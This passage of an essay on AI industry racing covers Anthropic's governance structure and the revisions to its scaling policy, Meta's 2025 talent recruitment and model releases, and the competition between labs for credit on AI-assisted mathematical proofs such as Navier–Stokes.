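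Mowshowitz draws two other points from the prospectus that bear on speed. Anthropic plans to have its models do more and more of the research that produces their successors, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. It also does not intend to slow down alone. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but the rest of the slowdown that Amodei called for in a September 2026 essay would have to apply to the whole industry.

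### Who controls Anthropic

Directors of an ordinary American company risk a lawsuit if they sacrifice shareholders' money for another cause. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have more freedom to do this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run, and adds that directors must consider the people the company affects.

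This form allows directors to put safety before profit, but nobody can force them to. Anthropic said it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, because of this weakness. The trust owns a special share, which mainly gives it the power to choose most of the directors.

| Seats on the board of seven | Who chose them before the listing | Who chooses them now |
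|---|---|---|
| Four | The trust | The trust, though staff may get a vote on one seat |
| Two | Holders of ordinary shares | A general shareholder vote |
| One | Outside investors with preferred shares | A general shareholder vote |

The founders jointly hold 50.1% of the general vote, however many shares the company sells. Those who bought ordinary shares in November split the other 49.9%, so outsiders lose any vote in which the founders act together. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if most of the founders cannot agree, their votes generally follow those of the other shareholders. The listing also removed the one seat that outside investors had controlled. That counts against the common fear that going public would hand the company to people who want quick profits.

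Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust, according to an academic paper described by Fortune (2026). The required majority would rise over time, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. Outsiders never learned exactly how this worked, because the company's charter contained no such provision. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, concluded that the provision must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

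Since the listing, the founders matter more than the investors. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees also have a narrower power over one of the trust's four seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, if the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and let employees decide instead. Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on that committee.

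This exception could matter a great deal, because four seats out of seven is the smallest possible majority, and in a dispute with the founders the trust could be sure of only three. In 2023 OpenAI's staff defeated their board by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's staff have a formal vote on the seat that could decide a similar dispute. Many of them also own shares, so a decision to stop selling a profitable model would cost them money. They might still support it, since some joined because of the company's caution.

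The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a dangerous project, they would have to find directors willing to overrule or replace the chief executive. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that directors chosen by the trust became a majority only in April 2026, more than two and a half years after Anthropic publicly described the plan. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the American central bank, and experts in global health, national security and physics. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was one of the first trustees but left in 2024. Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks better suited to good corporate governance than to judging the dangers of AI.

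Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who would say no if profit and safety conflicted. For now it would be the founders, because they run the company, hold most of the general vote and have allies on the staff. The trust would become more important after most of them left. Once the founders' special share disappears, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover slower, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. The structure protects Anthropic's caution quite well against shareholders, but much less if the founders themselves become less cautious.

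### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release without stronger safeguards. The policy ranked models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at ASL-2 show early signs of dangerous abilities, while those at ASL-3 could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it lacked the safeguards required for their level.

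| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Specific danger thresholds, each with required safeguards, and less frequent routine testing |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower security standard for ASL-3, which no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause alone; regular public risk reports and safety goals |

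The policy did change what Anthropic released. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help a novice make a biological weapon, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers. But it met the ASL-3 standard partly by relaxing the security requirements only eight days earlier. Anthropic may have learned that it could not yet stop a skilled employee from stealing a model, in which case the original requirements might have forced a pause.

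The February 2026 rewrite went much further, dividing Anthropic's plans into steps it would take whatever others did and steps it thought the whole industry should take. Stopping development until safeguards were ready now fell mostly into the second group. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic would delay its own work only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

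Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if a careful lab stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful lab would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its other reasons were that tests for dangerous abilities often produce unclear results, that governments had been slower to regulate than it had hoped, and that no single company could achieve the strongest security it had proposed.

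Anthropic acknowledged that rivalry led it to weaken a safety commitment. The admission is unusually good evidence because it embarrassed a company that markets itself as cautious. But it doesn't show that money was the motive. Although Anthropic had raised $30 billion less than two weeks before the change, it could have believed its argument about reckless rivals even if it had no investors.

The argument is reasonable, but it could have been made just as well in 2023. A promise to pause is useful only if it holds when rivals are close, since a lab with a comfortable lead gives up little by waiting. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that a convincing commitment by one firm could lead others to slow down. No lab is known to have slowed because of Anthropic's promise, but the company could rewrite that promise by itself, so it may never have been very convincing.

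The remaining condition may soon be tested. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned more than OpenAI, and its models are among the strongest on the market. If Anthropic is ahead, the only condition left in the February policy is that the risk be significant. That policy is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, in which Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

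### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic did hold a model back. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find serious flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic feared that criminals would use it before anyone could fix the flaws. It gave access through Project Glasswing to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to dozens of other organisations that maintain important software, and promised up to $100 million of free use.

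The danger was real, though perhaps narrower than the first headlines suggested. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

Anthropic gave up sales of the model to most of its customers for about two months. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Critics suggested that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve such an expensive model to everyone, and that keeping the first one secret was good publicity. Both may be true. The company's valuation more than doubled between February and May, but its revenue was also growing very quickly, so the publicity may have added little.

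Anthropic stated in its report on the model that its scaling policy did not require the restriction. It reflects well on the company's leaders that they were more careful than their rules required, but the restriction depended on their judgement, and they could decide differently next time without breaking any promise.

Anthropic's staff, who had used an early version of Mythos since February, also kept using the model during the restriction. The restriction delayed public access but did not stop the company from using Mythos to develop its next model. In the terms of the racing models, Anthropic reduced the danger of using an AI system of a given capability but did not slow the growth of capability.

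### What rivals copied

We would expect rivals to have adopted Anthropic's safety practices if the founding argument is right, and mainly to have hurried to match its products if the critics are right.

| What Anthropic did | What rivals did next |
|---|---|
| Published its scaling policy, September 2023 | OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024 |
| Released a model that could operate a computer by itself, October 2024 | OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 |
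| Released the coding agent Claude Code, February 2025 | OpenAI released Codex CLI in April 2025 and Google released Gemini CLI in June 2025 |
| Applied stronger safeguards against biological weapons, May 2025 | OpenAI did so in July 2025 |
| Restricted Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | OpenAI offered a hacking model to approved defenders a week later |

Rivals followed in both areas, often within a few months, though Anthropic was not always the cause. The evaluation group METR had helped develop the idea of scaling policies, and the British government asked several labs to publish theirs before a summit in November 2023. OpenAI had begun giving trusted security workers special access before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos. Google and OpenAI were developing their own coding agents and would have released something similar eventually.

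The safety practices that spread were mostly easy to adopt. Publishing a framework takes little effort, and filters that block questions about germs annoy few customers. Restraints that could make a lab fall behind spread less. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI also promised to stop developing a model that remained too dangerous after safeguards, but in April 2025 it added that it might relax its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Anthropic made a similar argument for rewriting its own framework ten months later, which brought it closer to OpenAI's position on when to stop development.

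Anthropic's safety research is a better example of what the founders hoped for. In May 2024 its researchers identified millions of patterns inside its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet corresponding to particular concepts, and showed that strengthening a pattern changed how the model behaved. OpenAI published similar work on GPT-4 two weeks later. Both studies required access to a large commercial model. But outsiders could do more of this work if labs gave them access, so these studies don't show that every careful research group must build its own frontier model.

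Anthropic's influence on law may matter more than its example. In 2025 it supported a California law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law binds OpenAI, Google and Meta whatever they think of Anthropic, although it does not require any of them to pause development. Anthropic has since spent money on American elections. It has also risked losing a valuable customer by refusing two military uses of Claude.

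Claude Code is the critics' clearest evidence. By bringing coding agents to market sooner, Anthropic probably gave every lab more money for compute and a faster way to do research. Anthropic's safety work would have to be very influential to make up for that, and nobody has yet measured how much dangerous behaviour its research has prevented at other labs.

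## Meta's hiring campaign of 2025

Meta could pay for AI research out of its advertising profits, but in 2025 it lacked a leading model. Its Llama 4 models, released that April, disappointed developers. Meta had advertised one model's high rank on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, but it had entered a special version tuned for conversation. The version developers could download ranked much lower. Meta also postponed the largest model in the series.

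Mark Zuckerberg responded by recruiting researchers himself. In *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem*, Goldman (2025) cites reports that Zuckerberg met candidates at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto and wanted a team of about 50.

### The stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI labs. Fortune (2025) reports that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta with a small group of colleagues. Meta's stake carries no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), announced that the company planned to distribute the money, so the payment did not fund Scale's growth. Meta therefore probably paid much of the price to hire Wang and his colleagues. The deal also gave Google and OpenAI, which bought data from Scale,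 a reason to look for another supplier.

Zuckerberg put Wang in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Palazzolo and Huang report in *What Zuckerberg's New AI Team is Good At* that the division had hired two executives and 14 researchers by early July, most of them from OpenAI. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, became its chief scientist.

### What Meta offered

Meta announced the Scale investment but has not published its researchers' contracts, so the figures for their pay are less certain. Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Bort and Temkin (2025), in *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*, cite a researcher who had moved to Meta and comments from a leaked staff meeting to show that nobody was getting such a bonus. Both sides may have been describing similar offers, because $100 million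 in shares paid over several years could loosely be called a $100 million signing bonus.

*Wired* reported pay packages of up to $300 million over four years. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called such statements false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) cites a Bloomberg report of a $200 million contract for the engineer who had led Apple's AI models team. Spread over four years, that would be $50 million a year, about three times what the median chief executive of a large American company earned in 2024. Several news organisations reported sums on this scale, so a few researchers probably received tens of millions of dollars a year, though the exact amounts are uncertain.

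### Why a few researchers cost so much

Very few people have trained a frontier model, because only a handful of companies can afford to. Labs keep much of what these people learn secret, including which promising ideas failed, how to mix the training data, and how to tell early that an expensive run is going wrong. But California rarely enforces agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor, so researchers who change jobs take that knowledge with them. A company that hires a well-known researcher may also attract others who want to work with that person.

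The cost of compute makes high pay easier to justify. Epoch AI estimated that Meta was using one million H100 equivalents in December 2025. A team directing 5% of them, or 50,000, would use about $880 million of compute a year at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour each. Hiring someone at $50 million a year would add 5.7% to that cost.

Meta could instead spend the $50 million on more chips. In the equation Tadepalli used, 5.7% more compute would raise the team's progress by about 2.5%. A recruit could match that by raising the team's research labour by just under 5%. In a team of 20, that means doing the work of two average members.

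The result depends heavily on how much compute the team directs. With only 1% of Meta's chips, the recruit would have to do the work of five or six people. The calculation also doesn't show that Meta had to pay so much, since a less famous researcher on $1 million a year might have done almost as well. But Meta could easily afford to overpay. It plans to spend over $600 billion in the United States over three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). An extra $1 billion of pay each year would add only 0.5% to that spending.

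### Who came, who refused and who left

Researchers joined Meta for computing power and colleagues as well as money. Zuckerberg said that recruits used to ask how many people they would manage, but now wanted as few people reporting to them and as many chips as possible. He was promoting his own lab, but the claim makes economic sense because compute makes a good researcher more productive. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had moved together from Google DeepMind to OpenAI, also moved to Meta together.

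Other researchers turned Meta down. Dario Amodei said that many of Anthropic's staff had done so, and that Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning commitment to a mission. The investment firm SignalFire had found earlier in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff into their second year or beyond, compared with 64% at Meta. These figures support Amodei's claim that people liked working at Anthropic, but they don't show whether people stayed for the mission or the money. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $1.5 trillion in November 2026. The value of each share rose less because the company issued new ones, but many employees who stayed for the mission also became rich.

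The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years to leave Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up he had helped found. Meta disputed the description of the offer. Tulloch refused at first, but joined Meta in October 2025 on terms that neither side has published. In *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, Albergotti (2026) reported that he was leaving less than a year later, that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse assistant, and that his reason was unclear. At least two other recruits had returned to OpenAI within weeks of joining Meta.

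Meta has continued to hire. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and joined Meta that August. High pay can evidently persuade researchers to move, but it is less effective at keeping them, because other labs can afford it too.

### How rivals responded

OpenAI began a full review of its pay, according to Particle.news' *Meta’s Superintelligence Labs Launches With 11 Senior AI Researchers*. In August 2025 the company promised special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, the largest reportedly worth millions of dollars. In October it let current and former staff sell $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a valuation of $500 billion.

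Such a sale reduces the appeal of a cash offer from Meta, because staff can get money for their shares without changing jobs. It may also make leaving easier, since someone who has already sold has less to lose. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division gave larger share grants and let shares vest sooner, according to Particle.news's *Meta’s Superintelligence Labs Scales Up With Nine-Figure Hires and PlayAI Acquisition*. Shares vest when they become the employee's to keep, usually in stages over several years.

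Amodei refused to match Meta's offers person by person. He argued that it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg happened to pick that person. Most of the industry did the opposite, and *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes Meta's rivals hiring key staff from Meta and from each other.

These moves may have accelerated progress by spreading methods between labs and giving more experienced people control of Meta's large stock of chips, even though they did not immediately increase the industry's supply of skilled researchers. Higher pay could also draw more scientists into AI, though training them takes years. A closer race could be more dangerous, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leading team takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller.

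### The end of Meta's older research programme

Yann LeCun, who had helped develop the methods behind modern AI, founded Meta's original AI research group, FAIR, in 2013. It worked much like a university department, with researchers choosing many of their own projects and publishing the results. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and the company's AI product and infrastructure teams, but spared the small group that contained many of the expensive new hires.

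LeCun left at the end of the year. He thought that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, would never reach human-level intelligence by themselves. He was working on "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will develop and use those predictions to plan. Meta was investing heavily in language models, and it had asked LeCun to report to Wang. In January 2026 LeCun told the *Financial Times* that Wang was inexperienced and that Meta's new recruits were too attached to language models. LeCun was by then starting a rival company, so he had a reason to criticise Meta, but his scientific disagreement with the language-model approach went back years.

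FAIR was already in decline, and the campaign hastened it. Joelle Pineau, who led the group, had announced her departure before the Scale deal, and Meta had already been moving people and chips towards products. LeCun's programme survived, since investors put about $1 billion into his new company in March 2026. But Meta lost a line of research that it could have kept in case language models stop improving.

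Meta's safety hiring is a less certain sign of its priorities. In June 2026 the company hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a safety start-up, then parted with them about three months later. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that Stone told Semafor the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". A Korean account, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속* (전, 2026), adds that he blamed a clash of working styles and said Meta was still working on safety. Meta may give safety a low priority, or this may have been an ordinary failed acquisition.

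### From open to mostly closed

Meta used to release its best models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run and modify the model without paying Meta for each use. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that releasing them was good for developers and the world, and that Meta's business was not selling access to models. In 2025, a month after founding the new lab, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

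| Date in 2026 | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August | Glimmer, a much smaller version of Muse Spark | Open weights |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed at launch |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed, sold by subscription or, for Muse Wonder, by use |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open weights, with limits on commercial use |

Wang said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Money is another plausible reason, since Meta now sells access to its models and would earn less if competitors could host the best one themselves.

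Even so, Meta still releases open models. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a wide margin, and thinks this model and another new release roughly halved the gap to the best Chinese open models. Meta now seems to release good models after building better ones, which gives outside researchers useful tools but leaves them behind the frontier.

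### How far Meta caught up

The new lab produced its first model nine months after its founding (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*). By September 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 was third on the Intelligence Index, a ranking that combines many tests, behind two Claude models (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). Muse Wonder Full, released in October, scored 56, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 (Chen, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, 2026).

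Two weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm that runs the index, replaced several of its tests and drew most of the new score from tests with private questions or answers. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, and Google came next. GPT-6 Astra, which had been three points behind Muse Wonder Full, was now ahead of it. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that the standard Muse Wonder scored 44 on the revised index, two points below the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

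Meta may have tailored its training too closely to the older tests. Muse Wonder Full came first on only one of the revised index's nine tests, and that test was also in the old index. But the revision also changed the mix of skills the index measures, which could have lowered Meta's ranking even without such training. Meta was clearly much closer to the frontier than it had been with Llama 4, though perhaps not as close as its third place in September suggested.

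Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of this recovery the hiring campaign caused. Llama 4 had failed even though Meta already had plenty of chips, which suggests that the company needed better researchers or better management. But Meta also used more compute, and its *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes training at a new gigawatt-scale data centre and a complete overhaul of the company's AI work.

### Pay, prestige and caution

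Meta's money could make up for lost prestige for a while. Its poor reputation meant it had to pay more to attract researchers, but it could afford to, and their work helped restore its standing. Money was less effective with people who cared about a mission or wanted to choose their own research. Prestige can also attract money, as it did when LeCun left and investors backed him, though Meta had passed over his ideas.

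How staff are paid may also influence how they view speed. Shares give staff at OpenAI and Anthropic a financial reason to oppose a long pause, just as they gave OpenAI's staff a reason to want Altman back in 2023. The value of Meta's shares depends mainly on advertising, so a delayed model would probably cost its researchers less, unless their contracts reward particular results. If shares were the main cause of haste, Meta's researchers should be more willing to slow down, but there is no good evidence that they are.

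Some employees have given up money because of their concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, or 85% of his family's wealth. The news site Vox later revealed the terms, and OpenAI then said it would not take back vested shares.

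Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, writing that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. In his letter, he cited personal reasons as well as worries about the world. Anyone who left Anthropic that month gave up their unvested shares just before the company's valuation roughly quadrupled.

These cases show that owning shares does not keep everyone quiet. But resignations may make labs less cautious, because the people most willing to give up money for safety no longer help make decisions.

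## The contest for mathematical results

Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever announces it first, a custom called the priority rule. In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton explained why the rule is so powerful. Scientists who publish a finding give it away, since anyone can then use it, and they keep only the recognition for having found it. Someone who makes the same discovery a month later has nothing new to give. This happens often, and Merton later collected 264 cases of several people making the same discovery.

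### What the priority rule does to research

The best measurements come from structural biology, which studies the shapes of large molecules such as proteins. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the shapes researchers have worked out. The archive records a date for each structure and a score for how well it fits the experimental data, so they could measure speed and quality without relying on a paper's fame.

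A scientist who spends longer on a protein structure usually gets a better one, but runs a greater risk that a rival will publish first. Because important structures attract more rivals, Hill and Stein expected scientists to rush the most important ones. They estimated each structure's importance by predicting how often other papers would cite it, using facts available before the project began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers on it.

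They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of this scale with structures at the 10th. The more important structures were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished these structures more than two months sooner, but at a quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

To check whether important proteins are just harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. Quality fell with importance less steeply in these groups than among other scientists, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the whole decline. A survey experiment covering several sciences found that researchers would work faster and check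 less on a project they believed was very competitive.

Later teams repaired most of the poor structures, but they usually had to repeat the experiment, which cost about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein's main estimate of the total cost since 1971 is $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion.

Scientists overestimate how much they lose by coming second. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that the losers of a race were less likely to publish in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations. Scientists expected to lose 59%, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). People hurry because of the loss they expect, so the priority rule may cause more haste than its real rewards would justify.

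### Go, proteins and the Olympiad

Google DeepMind was the first of today's labs to compete seriously for scientific prestige. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. The company then turned to predicting the shapes of proteins. Its AlphaFold system learned from the Protein Data Bank, the archive that Hill and Stein studied, and by 2020 it could predict many protein shapes almost as accurately as an experiment. That work earned Demis Hassabis and John Jumper their share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The physics prize that year went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for early work on neural networks, the method behind modern AI.

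The labs' rivalry over credit became public at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard in 2024. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. OpenAI announced its score on Saturday 19 July, soon after the closing ceremony, and had three former medallists mark its answers. Google DeepMind announced its score on Monday 21 July, with marks from the Olympiad's own coordinators.

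Hassabis wrote that his company had respected the organisers' request to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their applause. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that an organiser had asked OpenAI only to wait until the ceremony ended, and that it had. Since the two scores were equal, the labs could compete only over when they announced and how well their results were marked, and OpenAI announced first. Peer review takes much longer, and *Nature* published the paper on the 2024 silver medal in November 2025, according to Lean FRO, which develops the proof-checking language Lean.

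### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is pressure, ν is viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is an outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered one of its seven $1 million Millennium Prizes for settling whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Someone can win by proving that this never happens when f is zero, or by finding a case where it happens under a smooth force.

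Most researchers looked for a singularity using computer simulations. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead built one by hand from infinitely many layers. In their method, as Tao (2026) explains, large swirls amplify much smaller ones, which take over just in time to amplify the next layer. The force on each layer is smooth, but the total force can be rough, which the prize rules do not allow. As late as June 2026, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported results that seemed to favour a human approach over AI.

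Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent most of a year trying to make the force smooth. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. They first got results for related equations, including those for flow through porous materials. In August they succeeded with the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (ν = 0).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
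|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge make their breakthrough |
| 22 August | Lean confirms their proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and launches its agents |
| 5 September | The agents find a proof for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force |
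| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof in Lean and contacts the pair |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish, just before midnight |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its researchers set the unfinished model to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. About 100 agents needed 50 hours to find a singularity in the Euler equations without outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others tried to find a singularity, while the researchers used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, which lets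 a computer check every step.

The agents' singularity is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin strand. Its centre shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite. The other terms in the equation become enormous but almost cancel, leaving a smooth force.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the text the agents produced on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI budgeted about $50 billion for compute in 2026, or about $5.7 million an hour, so even $15 million is less than three hours' spending. A lab can compete for this sort of prestige without giving up much other research.

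OpenAI says the rumour was one reason it started. This admission is good evidence that rivalry changed the date of the proof, because it supports part of Buckmaster's complaint. But OpenAI also had a new model to test and would probably have tried it on famous problems before long. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had the model any sooner because of the rumour.

### Who deserved the credit

Buckmaster had put his drafts into Codex throughout the project. In an account quoted by Willison, he says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on them and got no answer. According to Willison, OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write the paper about OpenAI's proof, but it would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor.

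Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck denied OpenAI had used the pair's prompts or proofs. OpenAI was a little more cautious in its own announcement. It said that nobody had looked at the pair's data, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports a firmer statement, that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the earlier drafts.

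OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, though its Euler proof was quite different. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the basic method and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Outsiders would need OpenAI's training records to settle the question.

Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine for its article *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. Martínez-Zoroa said that "it would have been nice to do this ourselves" but that he was happy for Buckmaster. OpenAI acknowledged the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force and said it did not intend to claim the $1 million.

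The dispute also led to rushed work, the effect that Hill and Stein measured. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend weeks making their proofs readable. When they learned that word had reached OpenAI, they published early, and Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers was "AI slop". The haste made the proof harder to understand but not wrong, since Lean had already checked it.

Willison worries that a rumour of a solution may now be enough to make a lab spend millions of dollars to get there first. Mathematicians who fear this have a reason to stop discussing unfinished work, and they may also stop using the labs' tools for it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised this problem of trust on the day of the announcement.

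### Hundreds of proofs in October, and Riemann in November

On 6 October OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that each cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, far less than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% of the work came with a Lean proof. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for difficult mathematics.

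Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October. OpenAI published it eight days later, compared with three days for the Navier–Stokes proof.

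On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge answered OpenAI's September proof with a stronger one, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force. Their approach differs from their earlier work. They used a computer to build a flow that almost repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. The table draws on Tao (2026), *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

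| Result of 20 November | People | Part played by AI | Form of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity in the Euler equations, no outside force | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu | Heavy assistance | Readable paper and Lean |
| Singularity in Navier–Stokes, no outside force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Heavy use | Rough paper and Lean |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Anthropic's internal model | Lean only |

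The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for large enough s. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every value of s that makes the function zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If this is true, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a number x is never wrong by much more than √x.

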